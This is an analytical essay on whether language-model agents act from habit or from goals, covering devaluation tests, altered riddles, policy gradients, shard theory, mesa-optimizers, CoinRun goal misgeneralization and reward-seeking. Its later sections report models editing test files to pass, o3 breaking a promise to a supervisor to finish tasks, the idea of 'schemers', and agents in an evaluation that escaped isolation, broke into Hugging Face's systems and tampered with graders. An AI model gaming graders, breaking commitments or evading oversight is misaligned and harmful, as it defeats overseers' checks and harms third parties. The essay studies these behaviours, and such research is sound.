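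This change to fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B repeat unsuitable actions less often. Its average success rate on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on rose from 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 47.6%. Two other models improved by 5.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The wrong task had to be similar to the right one, since randomly chosen tasks hardly helped. A similar change to reward training reduced Qwen3-4B's repetition of old actions in WebShop only from 34.8% to 28.4%.

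### Devaluation or a shortcut?

Changing the task resembles devaluation because the action has the same result as before, but the user no longer wants it. However, Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, while the language models read the new goal in their prompt. Since the prompt is also the cue, even a system with only links from cues to responses might respond differently. So switching to the safe doesn't show that the model chose it for the result. If the model keeps using the drawer, we can conclude only that the task had too little influence.

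Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what its trainers intended. In a recording, someone who picks up a phone and walks to a drawer will usually put the phone in it. A network can predict that action from the task or from the preceding steps, and both lower the loss. This would also explain why restating the task doesn't solve the problem, since the network can learn to copy the task and still predict the action from the preceding steps.

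Habit and shortcut learning make almost the same predictions here, because a value-free habit is also a link from a cue to a response that leaves out the goal. An experiment could separate them by holding repetition constant. Suppose two copies of a model see the same phone-to-drawer step 1,000 times, but one copy also sees the same situation with other tasks that require other actions. For that copy, the preceding steps no longer predict the action, so shortcut learning predicts little persistence. A habit that depended only on how often the response had occurred would be equally strong in both copies. (The test wouldn't work for versions of the habit rule in which performing one action weakens the others.)

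On the present evidence, shortcut learning explains the results at least as well as habit does, and it assumes less. People's habits often begin as actions they choose for a purpose. This study does not show that the models ever chose the recorded actions for their outcomes.

An agent can also be sensitive to a goal and still be drawn to irrelevant cues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The agent always fetched the key when it was needed. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and when one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the agent took that route 67.3% of the time. The second figure shows only a mild preference, since taking that route required no detour.

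### Familiar puzzles with small changes

Altered puzzles provide better evidence that familiar cues trigger familiar responses. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

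Nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 people answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Performance varied among the models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the altered riddles literally.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. We would expect this from a habit, because practice helps in the usual situation but hurts when a familiar cue appears in an unusual one, as in James's example of people who take out their own latchkey at a friend's door.

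One objection is that the models are making a reasonable guess, since questions that resemble riddles nearly always have a trick and a small difference might be a typing error. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still aren't checking what the question requires. An earlier study, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), tested the typing-error explanation by telling models that its altered school problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. This helped somewhat, but the models still often gave the familiar solution.

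The comparison with people is limited because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had often memorised it. People who knew a riddle by heart might make the same mistake. These experiments also don't test devaluation, since they change which answer is correct rather than the value of the result.

### A devaluation experiment for language models

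Schulz and Scheuber have designed a proper devaluation experiment. They wanted to compare excess habit and weak goal-directed control as explanations of obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a 2011 experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues, patients learned to give rewarded responses as well as other people did. But they knew less about which outcome each response earned, and more often kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless. The design would induce the same behaviour in an agent and find out which explanation fits it:

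1. Reward a language-model agent for particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Present the cues again without feedback.
4. Test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Disable the pathway that links the cue directly to the response, and repeat the test.

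If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results:

| | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and extended training | Only the copy with extended training keeps responding | Both copies keep responding |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Intact | Impaired |
| Disabling the cue-to-response pathway | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome | The agent keeps responding |

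Nobody has run the experiment, as Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge. The last row is the most informative, because a model could produce the behavioural pattern for excess habit by imitating what it has read about habits. A told copy would help to check for this. But researchers would have to find a cue-to-response pathway before they could disable it, and current networks rarely have parts that separate cleanly.

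The agent must also be able to observe and recognize the outcome. A rat can taste a pellet, so it can learn that pellets are bad without touching the lever. In ordinary reward training, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to change the weights, and the agent may never see it. The experimenter would have to show the agent a distinct outcome, such as a blue token, and then change the token's value in a setting without the original cues. Telling the agent that blue tokens are worthless would be easier, but would mostly test whether it follows instructions.

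Stopping would also be ambiguous. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal can pass a devaluation test without planning ahead if it has stored which situations usually follow each action and combines this forecast with the situations' new values. To detect this, researchers would have to change where an action leads as well as what its outcome is worth.

Schulz has already run a related experiment, which suggests the training part of the design is practical. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), he trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. One copy's rewards depended on its own answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz and Scheuber report that when both copies took the same actions, the one with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 cases. The experiment tested a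 theory of learned helplessness, the passivity that animals show after shocks they couldn't control. It doesn't show whether the copies had formed habits, because it never made an outcome worthless.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People strengthen a habit by acting on it, but a deployed model's weights stay fixed, so giving the same answer a million times doesn't make the model any more likely to give it again. Repetition can still have an effect within one conversation, because each response becomes part of the context for the next. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can get stuck in a loop when a task requires the same output repeatedly. Researchers sometimes treat persistence at a task as a sign of goal-directedness, and such a loop would look like persistence. Unlike a human habit, the loop ends with the conversation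 unless someone trains the model on the transcript.

The cue for a human habit is usually a recognisable part of the surroundings, such as a cinema seat or a cup of coffee. A model receives its goal, instructions and surroundings in a single context, and any part of that context might act as the cue. In Liu's experiments the cue seems to have been the last few steps, and in the riddles it was familiar wording. Researchers can find the cue by changing one part of the context at a time, which is much harder to do with a person's surroundings.

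Habits also save people effort. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token, however familiar the response is. It also doesn't get tired, so exhaustion can't make it fall back on old responses. Schulz had to simulate the effort of pressing a panel in the animal experiments by subtracting 0.2 from the reward whenever a copy gave a particular answer.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the nearest thing it has to deliberate effort. This reasoning sometimes interrupts a familiar response, but not always. Liu and colleagues compared their "xxxx" results with those from a version in which the models didn't have to write out their thinking. In ALFWorld, the request for written thinking raised the share of responses in which Qwen3.5-Plus asked about the task from 2.5% to 10.7%, but lowered it for GPT-5.6 Sol from 27.3% to 18.7%.

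Reasoning can even lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gave reasoning models altered versions of well-known problems. One was Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits were permanently infertile. A model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual puzzle. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model dismissed this as a typo. These errors resemble Dewey's example of the man whose bad posture shapes his idea of standing straight, because the reasoning that should correct the habitual response is itself biased towards it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

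Researchers can copy a model exactly, which is the main advantage of studying models. They can save its weights after 20 updates and after 800, give both versions the same test, and repeat the test as often as they like.

### Habits without character

Even if trained networks have habits, they may lack character in Aristotle's sense. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that training changes a model's dispositions and can create "robust and valuable habits". But a virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one can do the same thing, the first wholeheartedly and the second against a contrary desire. Good behaviour in a model likewise doesn't reveal what produced it. For Zare, character is a stable, integrated set of emotional dispositions, which requires three things that current language models lack:

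- **Something at stake.** Some internal condition must matter to the system's ability to keep going. A robot can't ignore an empty battery, but a model can ignore a sentence that describes one.
- **A continuing history.** Past events must change how the agent evaluates new ones. A memory file that the model rereads is only more text.
- **A self-model with lasting values.** The agent's values must persist when the context changes. Zare cites a 2024 study in which the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer.

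The best reply starts with the second condition. A person with severe amnesia can still be kind or cruel, so character doesn't seem to require memories of how it formed. Past practice matters because it changed the person, and training changes a model's weights in a similarly lasting way. Zare could answer that the person with amnesia formed that character while living a life they could remember. That describes how people acquire character, but it doesn't show that character can't be acquired another way. Zare acknowledges arguing for the three conditions without demonstrating that they are necessary.

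The first condition is also doubtful as an interpretation of Aristotle. He requires a virtuous agent to act with knowledge, to choose the act for its own sake and to act from a firm state of character. None of these involves a threat to the agent's survival. Zare needs the condition to explain why an emotion belongs to the agent, but someone who thinks an agent can value things without emotions of its own has no reason to accept it.

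The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks' dispositions are firm, which is Aristotle's test. Training on bad advice changed models' behaviour across many subjects, which is closer to Dewey's interconnected habits than to Ryle's single-track ones. But a little corrective training nearly eliminated the misaligned answers of Wang and colleagues' model, and a short instruction can change a model's persona. The change of persona may be weaker evidence against firmness than it seems, because an actor can play a villain without becoming one. Zare proposes testing what persists beneath the roles by pushing a model's activations away from their usual values for some time, then releasing them and observing whether its behaviour recovers. The test would compare this model with one that behaves the same way only because of a prompt. Recovery would be evidence of stability but not of virtue, since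 a vicious disposition could recover too.

Choosing an act for its own sake is harder to test. Aristotle thought that people who give in to temptation may say the right thing while doing the wrong one, and he compared their words to actors' lines. The model in Liu's experiment did something similar when it named the safe but used the drawer. But a weak-willed person acts on a desire against their own aim, and the experiment doesn't show that the model aimed to put the phones in the safe.

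## Does reward training install a goal?

Most of the models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned had learned by copying recorded actions. Reward training seems more likely to install a goal, because developers score the outcome and leave the network to find actions that achieve it. Whether it installs one depends on how rewards change the weights.

### How a reward changes the weights

The basic method is the policy gradient. The network gives each available action a probability, and the program samples one. The environment returns a reward, R, and the training program changes the weights, w, by

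Δw = η (R − b) ∇ log p(action)

Here η is the step size, ∇ log p(action) is the gradient of the sampled action's log-probability, and the baseline b is an estimate of the usual reward in that situation. The update makes an action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a network chooses between left and right, and both have a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1, applied directly to the scores. If the network goes right and earns 1, the score for right rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the score for left falls by 0.25. Other outcomes would have these effects:

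| Sampled action | Reward | Reward minus baseline | New probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Left | 0 | −0.5 | 0.622 |

Only the difference between the reward and the baseline matters, so a reward of 101 with a baseline of 100.5 would have the same effect as a reward of 1 with a baseline of 0.5. If the difference were always 1, the formula would be the ordinary update for learning to predict a demonstrated action. The reward is only a multiplier in the training program, so the network doesn't have to represent it.

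When an episode has many steps, the program applies the formula to each action, using the total reward that followed it. Many systems get the baseline from a critic, which learns to predict future reward. Researchers call the part that chooses actions the actor.

### Reinforcer or goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that agents trained with rewards won't mainly pursue reward. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training updates strengthen the computations behind this behaviour, which are for recognising rubbish, picking it up and moving it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training hasn't strengthened any computation aimed at button presses.

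Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have strengthened and that certain contexts trigger. It can be as simple as a reflex, or it can steer the agent flexibly towards an outcome such as a clean floor. That outcome accompanied reward in training but is not the reward itself.

The argument is about policy-gradient methods. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue predicted reward. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes success metrics from the target states that an agent acts to reach. Feedback during training shapes those target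 states.

A reward function can also fail to express what its designers want. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) discuss a proof that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based only on the latest experience ranks all of them above the rest. For example, suppose a delivery robot uses two streets equally often and should keep to the same side in both, either left or right. The total reward for left-left plus that for right-right equals the total for left-right plus that for right-left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

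*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the possibility that training produces an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The paper calls a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer.

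Such a network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. If every door in training is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors might search for routes to red things. If the doors were then blue and other objects were red, it would skilfully find its way to the wrong objects. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer in new situations to serve its own objective more reliably than the training objective, because it uses its own objective to compute its actions. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

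All of this is consistent with Turner's description of the update, since many small updates could build a search procedure. The disagreement is about what those updates usually build.

In their behavioural selection model (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from the rewarded behaviour and consider which motivations would have produced it and so survived training. Models with different motivations would behave alike in training. Examples in the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* include "fitness-seekers", which aim at reward or at being selected; "schemers", which score well to gain power for some other long-term goal; and "kludges", which combine several aims or tricks that happened to work in training.

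The differences appear when the situation changes. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests and then give it a job without any:

| What training produced | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Context-triggered tendencies | Does what the familiar cues trigger, even if it no longer helps |
| A search for ways to pass tests | Looks for a new route to its objective, such as writing tests it can pass |
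| A search for reward | Does what it expects a scorer to reward, if it expects one |
| A long-term goal that good scores served | Pursues that goal by other means once scores no longer matter |

The follow-up post acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's own deliberation might change its motivations, which could turn out to be the main influence.

What survives also depends on how selection works. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine copies of an agent that all face the same uncertain conditions. In 80% of generations the environment rewards completing a task, and in 20% it rewards following a rule of conduct. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. If a proportion p of the copies choose the task, growth over ten typical generations is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest when p is 0.8. Each copy is then rewarded 68% of the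 time on average, less than the 80% it would get by always choosing the task. But a population that always chose the task would die out the first time conduct was rewarded.

A policy gradient with the same rewards would push the network towards always choosing the task, because that action earns more on average. An argument about which motivations survive in one selection process therefore doesn't automatically apply to another. Brennan and colleagues also tested small neural networks, but they say these experiments don't establish the mechanism in deployed language models.

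### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Only the coin gave a reward, and it was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

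In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The paper promotes a company's own training method, which reached 71.70% after someone chose between two candidate objectives, but the comparison above doesn't depend on it.

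Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and obstacles. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent also missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible, so seeing the coin may have influenced the agent slightly.

A simplified calculation shows why the coin's influence might be slight. Let the log-odds of going right rather than left be u + vx, where u is a general push to the right and v is the weight on seeing the coin. The coin takes up little of the screen, so suppose x is 0.2 when it is to the right and −0.2 when it is to the left. Both weights help to earn the reward during training, but x is always 0.2, so each update changes v by a fifth as much as u. If both start at 0 and u reaches 3, v reaches 0.6. The agent then goes right 95.8% of the time when the coin is to the right, and 94.7%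 when it is to the left.

Langosco and colleagues describe their result as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. An agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would behave this way, but so would an agent that only tended to go right. To narrow down the possibilities, they let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there. The agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases.

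This rules out the wall as the actor's goal, but the agent might still have had the goal of getting as far right as possible. To distinguish that goal from a tendency to go right, researchers could build levels where the only route to the far right starts with a long detour left. An agent with the goal should take the detour if it can work out the route, while one with only the tendency should keep pushing right against whatever blocks it. As with devaluation in animals, the test has to make the usual action useless for the supposed goal.

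In another of their experiments, what the agent learned looks more like a cue-triggered tendency. The agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was worthwhile. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. A goal of owning keys could explain this, but not why the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory, which it already owned.

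Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is heading for some goal or if it is following a fixed rule that maps what it faces to an action. In a simple grid, they constructed paths to where a goal had been during training, after the goal had moved. The negative log-probability of these paths was 14.1 on the goal hypothesis and 30 on the rule hypothesis, so the paths were about 8 million times more probable on the goal hypothesis. But the rules could respond only to the type of square directly in front of the agent. A rule such as "go up, then right" would have been a stronger alternative.

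More varied training greatly reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made Langosco's agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level went on to find them anywhere. In both cases, going right no longer always earned the reward during training. The agents may have learned the intended goal, or they may have learned a tendency to approach coins.

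### How fully a model uses its abilities

A language model can receive a new goal in its prompt, so researchers can measure how well it pursues goals without finding out which ones training installed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

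In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and a separate test of its measuring shows that it could reach 18 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

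Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the task. Encouraging prompts helped somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the measure is still useful.

A low score may mean that a model pursues its goal only weakly, or that it can measure blocks and build towers but is bad at combining the two, which Yuan and colleagues found to be a separate skill. A high score could come from pursuing the goal, or from a trained routine of measuring things several times.

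According to Abel and Ho, goals combine flexibly with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury while training for a marathon will start stretching if they learn that it helps. Researchers can test whether a language model has a goal in this sense by changing its beliefs about how to achieve the goal and observing whether its actions change to match.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

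In his 2022 argument, Turner assumed that an agent would begin training without any concept of reward. He has since accepted that language models learn about rewards in pretraining, so reward training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reward-training run that included no safety training. The researchers used Slocum's method of fine-tuning on synthetic documents to change what each version believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

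One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. The researchers set the two authorities against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

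| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that the leadership wanted honesty evidently made little difference. But the broken promises nearly stopped when it learned that the grader wanted honesty.

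This looks like the pursuit of a goal. The late version used new information about the grader to choose its action, and it usually left the task unfinished when it believed honesty would score better. This result comes close to meeting Turner's own test for a reward-seeking agent, which is whether it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

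The result also fits a context-triggered tendency. Training on coding tasks might have strengthened a routine of working out what the grader checks and doing that. The routine would respond to new beliefs about the grader, but it might not operate outside coding tasks or lead the model to seek control over its own reward. Both explanations meet Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, which requires only that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

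The tests also included harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its choices changed much less when the other three authorities conflicted with one another, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply learned more from the documents. But the increase was uncertain in some of the coding tests, most tasks were short, and all these results come from a single training run.

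The researchers then examined two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For one style choice, they measured how much more often each model used a style when the documents said the grader preferred it. Learning to cheat raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to do that. It could be a goal of pleasing graders or a general routine of checking what graders prefer. The small effect in Kimi suggests that rewarding cheating doesn't always produce much of either.

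### Reasoning about graders

Models sometimes write about how someone will score them. Højmark and colleagues report that an early and a late version of o3 did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts in tests designed to bring this out, and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. If the written reasoning caused those actions, that is evidence that the models pursued a good score. But the models could also have learned to write "the grader wants this" simply to mean that something would do the task well.

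A model that sides with the user may still be pursuing reward. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it predicted that graders would reward this choice. The prompt had stated both preferences, which made the conflict look like a test. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead.

A model's activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model therefore used this representation to earn reward. It might have had a good score as its goal,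 or it might have thought about the grader as a routine that helped it complete its tasks.

Brennan and colleagues describe a more dramatic case from an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents had separate cybersecurity tasks and were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a software package registry that they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the tasks.

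Turning a package registry into a message board looks more like a search for new ways to reach an outcome than a fixed response to a familiar cue. But the investigation also found agents that refused to take part, held back, or helped others with no benefit to themselves. A single goal of getting a high score doesn't explain this variety. Under shard theory, different contexts would trigger different tendencies, some of which can themselves steer towards outcomes. The agents' behaviour fits a mixture of goal-seeking and context-dependent tendencies, but as Brennan and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish how the agents came to behave this way.
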